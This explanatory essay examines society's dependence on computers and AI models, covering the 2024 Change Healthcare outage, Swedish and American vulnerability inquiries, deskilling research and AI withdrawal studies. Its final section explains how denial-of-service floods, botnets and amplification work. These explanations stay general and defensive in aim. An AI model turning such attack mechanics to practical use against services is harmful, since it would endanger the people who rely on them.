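# Dependence on computers and AI as a vulnerability to denial of service and coordinated attack

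## What it means for a society to depend on computers

Hospitals, banks, power companies, water utilities and shops do most of their daily work through networked computers, and they are giving a growing share of skilled work to AI models that run in distant data centres. This is cheap and usually reliable, but an attack or a chance fault that stops the computers can hurt everyone who has no other way to get the work done. Governments have worried about this since the 1970s.

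Filling an ordinary prescription depends on several systems that the customer doesn't see. The doctor's software sends the order over a network. The pharmacy needs electricity for its terminals and refrigerators. Staff look up the patient's identity and insurance policy, the insurer's computer accepts the claim and returns a price, a card network moves the payment, and a stock database records that the box has left the shelf. One company, Change Healthcare, forwarded prescriptions from doctors and processed insurance claims for pharmacies across the United States. In February 2024, it disconnected its systems after hackers got into them. A customer in Oakland, California, told KQED (2024) that her local pharmacy had said it was "totally shut down".

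### Use and dependence

UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, estimated that the outage forced more than 90 percent of the country's roughly 70,000 pharmacies to change how they processed claims, but that only a small number of patients could not get their prescriptions "at some price" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). That estimate comes from the company with the most to lose, and "at some price" could include a lot of hardship. Pharmacies in Alaska asked patients to pay cash up front or gave them medicine "on loan", according to the Anchorage Daily News. Still, pharmacies clearly used the system far more than patients depended on it to get their medicine.

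A society depends on a computer system if losing it would cause serious harm before a fallback could take over. A fallback is another way of doing the same job, such as paper records, cash, manual controls or a second provider. People often use "depend" more loosely, as Ellis, Fisher and colleagues (1997) did in *Report to the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection* when they wrote that organisations depended on computers to the point where an outage "significantly hindered" their daily operations. Nearly every American pharmacy depended on Change Healthcare in this looser sense. The stricter definition fits most of them less well, because they turned out to have a fallback, though it was slow and expensive.

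The harm from an outage depends partly on how long it takes for a substitute to take over. *Cyberattack Against Commercial Prescription Program Hamstrings Military Pharmacies Around the World* (2024) reports that, after the attack on Change Healthcare, the clinic at Yokota Air Base in Japan announced that it could not fill new prescriptions. Later the same day it posted that headquarters had ordered a workaround, but for those hours it had no working fallback. Other military pharmacies processed claims by hand and filled acute prescriptions first, according to Joint Base San Antonio. This made sense because a patient with a week of tablets left can wait out a two-day outage, while a patient who needs an antibiotic tonight may be seriously harmed by waiting. The pharmacy at the Lackland base in Texas dispensed more than 70,000 prescriptions while the system was down, according to the Military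 Health System's *Military Pharmacies Restored to Full Operations After Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024).

The harm from an outage depends on how many people lose the service, how long they lose it, and what else they can use in the meantime. The number of people who use a system on a normal day is a poor guide to any of this.

Availability, the standard engineering measure, is the share of time a service works for those who need it. Availability alone does not measure how much outages disrupt the people who depend on the service. A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year. That could mean a minute and a half every day, which a pharmacy would hardly notice, or one whole working day.

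Operators raise availability through redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when one fails. *Critical Foundations* (1997), by the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, reported that the US Federal Reserve had three widely separated sites, each able to handle the full volume of its wire transfers. Redundancy duplicates the same method, whereas a fallback uses a different one. If all three sites ran the same faulty software, the spares would help little, but a bank that could still settle payments on paper would keep operating.

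Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, communications, health care and payments. The commission's test was whether losing a system would have a "debilitating impact" on defence and economic security. Electricity clearly meets that test, but before 2024 most people would probably not have thought of a claims processor as critical infrastructure.

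### Accidents, attacks and coordinated attacks

The cause of a computer outage matters to the people planning for the next one, even if it matters little to the customers affected. Accidents happen at random, but an attacker can choose the worst day, target the fallback as well, and attack again after engineers have repaired the damage.

An accidental failure can be hard to tell from an attack at first. In June 1991, one mistyped character in switching software disrupted 6.7 million telephone lines in Washington, D.C., for several hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that an attack might have looked much the same. The confusion persists. KERO's *Cybersecurity incident impacting nation's pharmacies*, a television station's story on the Change Healthcare outage, linked to AT&T's assurance that its own widespread outage was not a cyberattack.

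Denial of service is any deliberate act that stops rightful users from getting a service, whether by flooding, damaging, locking or withdrawing it. A DDoS attack floods the service from many machines at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one hacker flooded an internet provider in New York in 1996 and practically cut off 6,000 individuals and nearly a thousand business customers for a week.

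Coordinated hostile action is a set of attacks on several systems, timed and chosen so that their effects combine. The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection thought that the attackers could use the same tools as ordinary hackers, and that the difference might lie in how carefully they chose their targets and synchronised their attacks. The Commission also warned that each incident would look local at first, so officials might take weeks or months to see a pattern.

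Wide damage is weak evidence of a coordinated attack. A single break-in at Change Healthcare caused a national outage because so many pharmacies relied on that one company, a condition known as concentration.

### Sweden, 1979: permits for vulnerable systems

Three official inquiries shaped the subject. The first began in May 1977, when Sweden's defence minister appointed a seven-member committee to study the vulnerability of the computerised society. Its instructions already set out the main worries, which were that about 80 percent of the country's data processing took place in or near the big cities, that one service bureau might hold the records of tens of thousands of firms, and that returning to manual routines was becoming harder every year.

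*ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* (1979), the final report of Sårbarhetskommittén (SÅRK), sorted the dangers into two groups. The first group came from outside the systems: crime, terrorism, political pressure, war and natural disaster. The second consisted of weaknesses that Swedish organisations had built into their systems: concentration, links that let a fault in one system disturb others, undocumented programs that only their author understood, and reliance on foreign suppliers for everything from spare parts to printer ribbons. A union could have a large effect by calling only computer staff out on strike.

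The committee concluded that vulnerability was "unacceptably high", in peacetime as much as in war. It saw almost no way to return to manual systems, and expected that a return without careful preparation would bring chaos and then a fresh start from nothing. Nobody had chosen this outcome, which arose because agencies and firms had computerised one at a time, early machines had favoured large central systems, and no one had assessed the combined risk.

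SÅRK based its judgement that vulnerability was "unacceptably high" on weaknesses identified largely through interviews with large users and suppliers and comments on an interim report, rather than on a record of disasters. It acknowledged that many of the dangers it listed were fairly unlikely to materialise, that a list of risks tends to read too darkly, and that modern society was fragile for other reasons too, such as oil imports.

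It nonetheless proposed the strongest remedy of the three inquiries. Its draft vulnerability act would have required permits for computer use throughout the public sector, except in the armed forces and in cases that plainly carried no risk. The Data Inspection Board, Sweden's existing privacy regulator, would have examined each system and its manual backup routines before the system went into operation, but would have refused permits only in rare cases. Private firms would have needed permits only for population registers and for lists of people who might interest a foreign intelligence service. Important banks, manufacturers, transport companies and retailers would have had to tell the Board which systems they ran and where. Two members of the inquiry entered reservations.

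By 1986 a Swedish Vulnerability Board was sponsoring a method of risk analysis called Security by Analysis. The consultancy Butler Cox (1986) found that organisations in Sweden had extensive experience with the method, but that its own client organisations elsewhere had surprisingly little experience with risk analysis.

Foreign readers disagreed about how much was new. Ware (1981), in *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, published by the American research institute RAND, argued that the claim "a computer is different" was often mythology, and that dangers such as data circuits crossing many countries had technical or other answers. His objection is a good one for data circuits. Knoppers (1982), in *Report on Vulnerability*, a study for the Canadian government, noted that satellites could make a country less reliant on cables through its neighbours. But Knoppers also thought that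 many activities had reached "a point of no return", with no manual substitute left, and another route for data does not help those activities. He added that the past gave very little guidance on rare events with large losses, so nobody could attach a believable probability to the worst cases, a difficulty that remains.

### The United States, 1991: a market that undersupplies security

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined why computers were so vulnerable. It identified poor design, accidents that disable systems, and attacks as sources of harm. The committee knew of no successful systematic attempt to subvert a critical computing system, and put this down to luck.

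The committee's main argument was economic. Buyers could not judge how secure a product was, so they did not pay for security, and vendors had little reason to supply it. Careful buyers were still exposed because their computers were connected to other people's. The committee compared a careless administrator to a polluting factory in a crowded district. Government programmes had not solved the problem. They had concentrated on keeping secrets and paid little attention to keeping data correct and systems available.

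Its six recommendations included a published set of generally accepted security principles, a repository of incidents, clearer export rules and a research programme. It recommended that vendors ship products with the security features already switched on and that users form emergency response teams. A new private non-profit body, the Information Security Foundation, would carry out much of the work, ideally under a charter from Congress. SÅRK would have had a regulator ask about the manual routine behind each public system, whereas the American committee focused mainly on making the computers themselves more trustworthy. Both approaches are sensible, since more secure computers fail less often and manual routines limit the damage when computers fail anyway.

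### The United States, 1997: efficiency and lost reserves

President Clinton set up the third inquiry, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, by executive order in July 1996. The order stated that private companies owned many of the critical infrastructures, so the government could not solve the problem alone. After fifteen months, the commission reported that it had found no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple the country, but that weaknesses were growing and the ability to exploit them was widespread. Physical attack probably remained the greater worry.

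Its most useful observation was that competition and deregulation had pushed companies to shed surplus stock and reserve capacity, and that many ran their "just-in-time" processes so tightly that they would struggle to recover from even a minor disruption. Computers made that efficiency possible, but companies lost the spare capacity that had let the older, clumsier arrangements absorb a shock.

The commission's treatment of the threat is less convincing. Analysts traditionally assess a threat by considering both capability and hostile intent. The commissioners argued that intent had become too hard to observe, so planners should concentrate on the capability to do harm, and they published an estimate that 17 million people had the skills for a cyberattack in 1996. By that measure, the threat grows as more people learn the skills, even if none of them intends an attack. Capability is a reasonable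 basis for deciding what to protect, but it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection preferred voluntary cooperation to regulation. It proposed industry clearing houses for sharing information about attacks, a warning system, more research and a coordinating office in the White House. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the proposed budget at $500 million a year, double the existing sum. Victims reported only about 17 percent of attacks to the police, which helps to explain the emphasis on sharing information. An interagency review followed and led to Presidential Decision Directive 63 in May 1998, according to the IT Law Wiki's entry on the commission.

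A few years later, another expert committee was more reassuring. The National Academies' *Types of Threats Associated with Information Technology Infrastructure*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, judged that most companies could return to telephones and faxes for many important functions if the internet failed. The US Department of the Interior had been largely offline since December 2001 and was working more or less as usual. The committee thought the worst case was an attack on computers that amplified a physical attack, for instance by cutting off the emergency services' communications. It also expected its reassuring assessment to become less accurate over time, because reliance on the internet was likely to grow.

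### From dependence to harm

Put beside the pharmacy outage, these inquiries suggest a chain with five links.

1. **Lost alternatives.** People give up the other ways of doing the job: the paper forms, the spare stock, the second supplier, the staff who remember how.
2. **Interruption.** An accident or an attack makes the service unavailable.
3. **Simultaneity or spread.** The service fails for many users at once, or its failure brings down other systems, so that nobody nearby can help.
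4. **Duration.** The outage outlasts the stocks, cash and stamina that people have in reserve.
5. **Recovery.** Engineers restore the service, quickly or slowly, and staff work through what piled up.

Severe harm to a whole society generally needs the first four together, followed by a slow fifth. In May 2024 a cyberattack left some pharmacies of the American hospital group Ascension unable to fill prescriptions, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Some Rx fills paused as Ascension recovers from cyberattack*. The third was missing in that case, because other pharmacies nearby were still working and Ascension could send patients to them. Three months earlier, an Alaskan pharmacist had called her software supplier and been told that "everyone's down right now". Her pharmacy used cash and credit to keep supplying medicine, but her staff then had to redo the prescriptions and bill them again,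 which she told the Anchorage Daily News had roughly quadrupled the work.

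## How people lose the ability to manage without a computer system

The Alaskan pharmacist could keep supplying medicine during the Change Healthcare outage because she could still take cash and extend credit. Organisations usually lose alternatives like these gradually, through decisions that each make sense at the time.

An insurance office that handles its claims on paper might buy a computer system that is faster and makes fewer mistakes. For the first year or so, the clerks keep the old forms in case the system breaks down, but it rarely does. The manager stops replacing clerks who leave, because there is less for them to do, and eventually somebody throws the forms out. The remaining clerks forget how to price a claim by hand, and any hired later never learn.

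At this point the office could still go back by hiring and retraining people, but that gets much harder once everyone it deals with has adjusted too. Pharmacies that used to post paper claims now send electronic ones, the printer has stopped making the forms, and customers expect an answer in seconds instead of a fortnight. The office can't return to paper unless they all do. This process ends at what Knoppers calls the "point of no return", when no manual substitute is left.

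Each step saves money that appears in the accounts every month. The cost appears only during an outage, which makes it easy to overlook.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

The classic account of fading skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considered process plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer does the routine work and a human operator stands by. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

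Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had little practice. Their knowledge fades along with their manual skill, because people remember best what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

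Watching the system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Some operators resisted losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

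The most worrying point in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) concerns the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. A manual fallback could therefore pass every test for twenty years and then fail once the last of the former manual operators had retired. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

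*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on a handful of earlier studies, and it gives no estimate of how fast skills fade. It applies better to a reactor operator, who may have only seconds to act, than to a claims clerk, who can stop and look up the procedure if a copy exists. In offices, missing staff and missing forms may matter more than lost skill.

### Measuring dependence by taking the system away

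The most direct way to measure dependence is to withdraw the system and see how much work people still get done. A full measurement needs four numbers: output before anyone adopted the system, output with it, output just after its removal, and output once people have had time to adjust. Here they are for the insurance office, with invented figures:

| | Clerks | Claims per clerk per day | Claims per day |
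|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| With the system | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Just after removal | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Four weeks after removal | 14 | 18 | 252 |

Removing the system cuts output by 480 claims a day, or 80 percent. Only 200 of those claims were gained by adopting the system, since the office used to process 400 a day by hand. Another 200 are lost because ten clerks have left, and the last 80 because the remaining ten now process 12 claims a day each by hand instead of 20. If the office had kept all 20 clerks and kept them in practice, it would have lost only a third of its output.

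Four weeks later, the office has hired four people and everyone has relearned most of the old routine, but output is still well below the original 400 claims a day. New claims have kept arriving at 600 a day. If output stayed at 120 for those 20 working days, the backlog would be 9,600 claims, or 16 days of work at full speed. After the system comes back, the office can only keep pace with new claims, so it needs overtime to clear the backlog.

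People who leave out the first of the four numbers can badly overestimate what a system is worth. Someone who compared this office's output with and without the system today would credit it with 480 claims a day, although adopting it added only 200. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses recent research which argues that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity, partly because workers' skills degrade. In the paper's own model, the net gain from more AI assistance can disappear when skills change with use and the AI is unreliable.

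Even an 80 percent drop in output may do little harm if the claims can wait a month.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The trial covered about fifty classes, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions during the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, others used a version that gave hints without giving away the answer, and the rest practised without AI.

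Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a test of the same topic, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a version of the study's paper, suggests that pupils tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

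Random assignment makes the result credible for these pupils, but they all came from one school and the experiment covered only four sessions. The pupils were also still learning the material, so the experiment shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill but doesn't test whether trained workers lose skills they already have.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well Polish doctors who regularly used AI performed colonoscopies without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres during the three months before an AI detection tool arrived and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma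 fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors were now missing adenomas in about six more of every hundred patients, or roughly a fifth of those in whom they would previously have found one.

HMP Global Learning Network reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real drop could be small or large. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Fortune (2025).

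The cause is uncertain too. Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients in different months, so anything else that changed at the four centres could have affected the rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone. Three months also seems very fast for specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to looking less carefully, a habit that might reverse much faster than a lost skill would return. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as "a reassuring signal".

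Using AI can make people better at a job when the AI is unavailable. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) summarises their research with Lindsey Raymond on 5,179 customer-support agents, about 1,300 of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant went down unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still outperformed agents who had never had it, apparently because they had learned and remembered the answers. This finding does not compare the agents with their own earlier performance.

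These results fit together reasonably well if people keep the skills they continue to practise. Support agents could use, adapt or reject each suggestion while they dealt with the customer, and pupils who got hints still had to finish the problem. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer. The colonoscopy tool took over some of the noticing, the skill that seemed to weaken. This is only a pattern across three very different settings, but it suggests that people can use AI without losing skills.

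### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

From 1 April 2023 until late that month, Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, over privacy concerns. This gave economists a natural experiment, because many programmers work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that timestamps their activity.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. They thought programmers had probably lost the time looking for ways around the ban.

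That 50 percent came from a narrow measure. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release (a version of a program ready for others to install). The ban roughly halved that share. Broader counts of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the main result changed. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users, identified by their newer accounts, became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality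 of their work rose too, possibly because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. But Italian users as a whole became about a third less likely to close issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers work through.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same four-week ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it began to four weeks after it ended. Among 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, they found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. They also found that ChatGPT had helped beginners' productivity the most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it.

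The 6.4 percent estimate deserves the most weight because it covers the whole ban and the most users. Still, two teams studied the same event and disagreed about whether beginners gained or lost, so their results probably depend a lot on choices such as which activities to count and which countries to compare.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was a weak test of dependence. ChatGPT had been out for only about four months, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, kept working, and so did rival chatbots. Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, jumped in the days after the ban.

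AI coding tools have also become much more useful since 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that coding activity rose by 40 percent with autocomplete tools and by a cumulative 180 percent once developers had autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50 percent. Even by that measure, programmers would now lose far more without these tools than the Italians did.

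### Withdrawals and outages in 2026

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. It measured how often their pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, became part of the project within seven days.

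The Fable 5 users switched models almost at once. While they had Fable 5, 82 percent of their pull requests named it. During the suspension fewer than 1 percent did, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of accepted changes by only 1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The programmers did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before Fable 5 came out and 5.0 a day during the suspension.

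The measure had little room to rise, since more than 90 percent of changes went through anyway, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 percent had been merged by the programmers who wrote them. More importantly, Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, which is too short a time for anyone to forget how to program. Hua measured how much programmers lost by using the next best AI model, so we can't infer from the result how they would have managed without AI.

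In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea, six of them students, to keep a diary while giving up all AI chatbots for four working days, so they could not switch from one to another. The participants found ordinary web searches tiring, accepted lower standards in their writing, and put some tasks off until the study ended. Some asked other people for help and found that help better than the chatbot's.

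All ten participants said AI had got in the way of learning or developing skills. One junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate who had never done a coding task without ChatGPT said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The researchers selected people who relied heavily on AI, so the study can't show how common such problems are. The participants also knew they would have their chatbots back in a few days.

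The other evidence from outages is weaker. Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* that an AI failure may harm people's thinking and judgement beyond the immediate loss of help, and they called for fallback routines. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, but people who post about an outage are probably the ones it bothered most. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study whether the chatbot leads small investors to trade alike, so it is more about the chatbot's influence than about people's dependence on it.

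### Would people adapt?

A sceptic might say that short withdrawals make people look more dependent than they are, because people struggle for a day or two and then find another way to do the job. Italian programmers were publishing releases at the normal rate again by the third working day of the ban, and Fable 5 users hardly seemed to notice the suspension.

But the programmers in both cases could switch to something else. Italians could reach the same chatbot through a VPN, and Copilot and Opus 4.8 did much the same job as the missing tool, so nobody had to relearn anything. The insurance office has no second system, so it recovers only as fast as it can hire people and they can relearn the work. The undergraduate who had never coded without ChatGPT would have had no old skill to recover. I therefore expect losing one AI model to matter little to most programmers today, but losing all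 of them at once could matter a great deal.

Short withdrawals can also make people look less dependent than they are. The South Korean participants could postpone work for four days, but they could hardly have done so for four months. Stocks run down and backlogs grow over time, so a delay that does almost no harm in the first week may become serious in the fourth.

A better test would be to remove every AI tool for several months from an organisation that had already cut its staff. Few employers would volunteer, so the best evidence will probably come from a long, unplanned outage.

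## How a computer service is made unavailable

Someone could deliberately cause a long outage in three ways. They could flood a service with false requests until it could no longer handle real ones. They could break in and lock or destroy the computers and data behind it. Or, if they supplied the service or governed the company that did, they could cut it off without hacking anything.

### How a flood works

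Every service has a limit on how much it can handle at once, and it can't always distinguish real requests from false ones. Suppose a pharmacy chain's server can handle 10,000 requests a second and normally receives 6,000. If an attacker adds 54,000 false requests a second, the server receives 60,000 and can answer one in six. If it drops the rest at random, it answers about 1,000 real requests a second instead of 6,000.

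A customer's chance of finishing a task is even lower, because most tasks take several requests. If logging in, finding a prescription and paying for it takes five requests in a row, and the software stops at the first failure, only about one customer in 7,800 finishes. Most people will reload the page when a request fails, which adds to the flood of requests.

The chain could buy more servers, but it would need six times as many to answer every request, and the attacker could then send more. Filtering is usually cheaper. The server can handle 4,000 false requests a second on top of the 6,000 real ones, so a filter that removes 93 percent of the false requests leaves enough capacity for the real ones. A filter that removes only 80 percent still leaves four in ten real requests unanswered. Filters also block some real customers by mistake. At an error rate of 5 percent, the filter would turn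 away 300 real requests a second.

In this example the server runs out of capacity to answer requests, but a flood can also block a service before requests reach the server. If false traffic fills a network link's bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry each second, real requests get lost on the way. Even a perfect filter on the server would not help, so someone further upstream, such as the internet provider, has to filter the traffic. Network equipment can also fail when it receives too many packets, the small units in which data travels. Paganini (2026) reports in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* that floods of more than four billion packets a second have knocked out parts of routers.

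A server can run out of connections even when its network link is nearly empty. It sets aside a little memory for each open connection, and an attacker can use this up by opening thousands of connections and never finishing them. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) summarises figures from NetScout, a network monitoring company, showing that attacks lasting a minute or less have roughly doubled as a share of all attacks since late 2023. These short attacks strain connection tables and the software behind websites rather than the links.

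The last resource an attacker can exhaust is computation. Sending a shop's logo takes a server almost no work, while searching the shop's whole catalogue might take a thousand times as much. An attacker who requests only searches therefore needs far fewer requests to overload the server.

Cloudflare (2026), an American company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, estimates that a flood of 100 megabits per second, which many home fibre connections can send, is enough to overwhelm an unprotected server or website. A flood of 100 gigabits per second, a thousand times larger, can knock most unprotected data centres offline. Above 1 terabit per second (Tbps), ten times larger still, a flood strains even major internet infrastructure.

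### Botnets and amplification

Attackers usually send the traffic from machines that belong to other people. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that one operator controls. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly things like digital video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators sold access to other criminals, so a customer could launch a large attack without knowing how to hijack devices. Some victims received extortion demands, and some lost tens of thousands of dollars.

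None of this seems to require a state's resources. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of KimWolf, and its sources described the other prime suspect as a 15-year-old living in Germany.

KimWolf spread quickly because it could infect devices inside home networks, which routers normally shield from the outside. In January 2026, a security firm exposed the flaw that made this possible. The disclosure slowed KimWolf, but Krebs on Security reported that several rival botnets had since copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

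A botnet can also disrupt the networks that carry its outgoing traffic. Paganini describes serious trouble at broadband providers that were not the target but whose customers' infected devices were together sending more than 1.5 Tbps.

Amplification lets an attacker direct more traffic at a victim than the attacker sends. Some servers reply to queries from anyone, and their replies can be much longer than the queries. The attacker sends a 60-byte query with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends its 3,000-byte reply to the victim. This multiplies the traffic by 50, so an attacker who can send 1 gigabit per second delivers 50. The victim sees only the addresses of the servers, whose owners are at fault only for configuring them badly.

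The method depends on services that don't verify where a request came from. When a browser opens a web page, its computer and the web server normally exchange setup messages before any data flows. A forged sender address fails at this step because the server's reply goes to the wrong machine. The domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses, usually skips this step to save time.

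Attackers switch between such services quickly. Amplification attacks through CLDAP, a protocol that office networks use to look up users and machines, grew by 580 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026. They then fell by 99.5 percent in the third quarter, while amplification through DNS grew by 215 percent, according to Cloudflare's third-quarter report (2026). Fixing one set of badly configured servers is worthwhile, but attackers may just switch to another set.

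### Attacks in 2026

Cloudflare stopped 130 attacks larger than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third.

Attacks this large are extremely rare. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, or about 8,200 an hour. These attacks flood links and network equipment rather than web pages. Only about one in 72,500 exceeded 1 terabit per second, while 98 percent stayed below 1 gigabit per second and 96 percent ended within ten minutes. Small, brief attacks are typical of "booters", websites that sell short attacks to anyone who pays.

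Cloudflare suggests that the fall from 805 to 251 "possibly" reflects the police action against the four botnets, but that operation took place on 19 March, and the number of giant attacks rose sixfold in the following quarter. Perhaps other criminals took over the devices that the four botnets had lost, or perhaps some of the infrastructure survived for a while. A second police campaign, Operation PowerOFF, fits the timing a little better. In that campaign, 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 customers of attack-for-hire services and took down 53 internet domains. Cloudflare says it may be linked to a decline in traffic after a peak in April.

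Police action may have reduced giant attacks, but it did not stop small ones. Cloudflare's total for the third quarter was more than three quarters of its total for the first half. In September the FBI seized the domains of NightmareStresser, a booter that customers had used for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022 (Markovic 2026, *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*). By then, prosecutors in Anchorage and Los Angeles had spent eight years pursuing such services, charging twelve people and seizing more than 100 domains. NightmareStresser's survival for years under that pressure suggests that booters are cheap to operate and easy to replace.

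All these figures need some caution, because Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks. Its report for the first half of the year describes automated, permanent protection, which Cloudflare sells, as "a necessity". *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) examined 24 such reports from 22 companies and concluded that they mainly served to promote the companies' products and were often vague about their methods.

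The companies' counts also differ. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare reported 23.2 million network-layer attacks and NetScout, as Gibson notes, 9.1 million DDoS attacks of all kinds. The *European Cyber Report* from Link11, a German competitor, recorded 42 percent fewer attacks than before but record levels of bandwidth. Each company mainly sees attacks on its own customers and decides for itself where one attack ends and the next begins. That definition can greatly change the count. The U.S. Justice Department alleged that KimWolf had issued more than 25,000 attack commands, whereas the security firm XLab counted 1.7 billion over three days in November 2025, according to Paganini. XLab may have counted each command once for every device that received it. The trend within one company's figures is more informative than the totals, though gaining customers also affects the trend.

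A pharmacy can wait out most ten-minute floods. Cloudflare argues that even a short burst can leave routing problems and failed connections that take hours or days to clear. That is plausible for some networks, but the company gives no example and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Floods can also last much longer. In the third quarter, the longest attack from botnets based on Mirai, a widely copied piece of botnet software, lasted 49.7 hours. An attacker can come back every day for a week, as political attackers have done since the floods against Estonia in 2007. Even so, a flood leaves data and machines intact, and the service normally recovers soon after the traffic stops.

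### The largest attack and the largest defence

The largest publicly known flood reached 31.4 Tbps in November 2025. It came from the Aisuru and KimWolf botnets and lasted 35 seconds, according to Paganini, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. Thirty-five seconds at the peak rate would be about 137 terabytes of data, enough to fill more than a hundred ordinary laptops. Cloudflare mentions no larger flood in either of its reports on 2026.

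*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, estimated that Aisuru had infected between one and four million machines. If all of them had taken part in the attack, each would have had to send only 8 to 31 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle. As home connections get faster, the same number of hijacked machines could do more damage.

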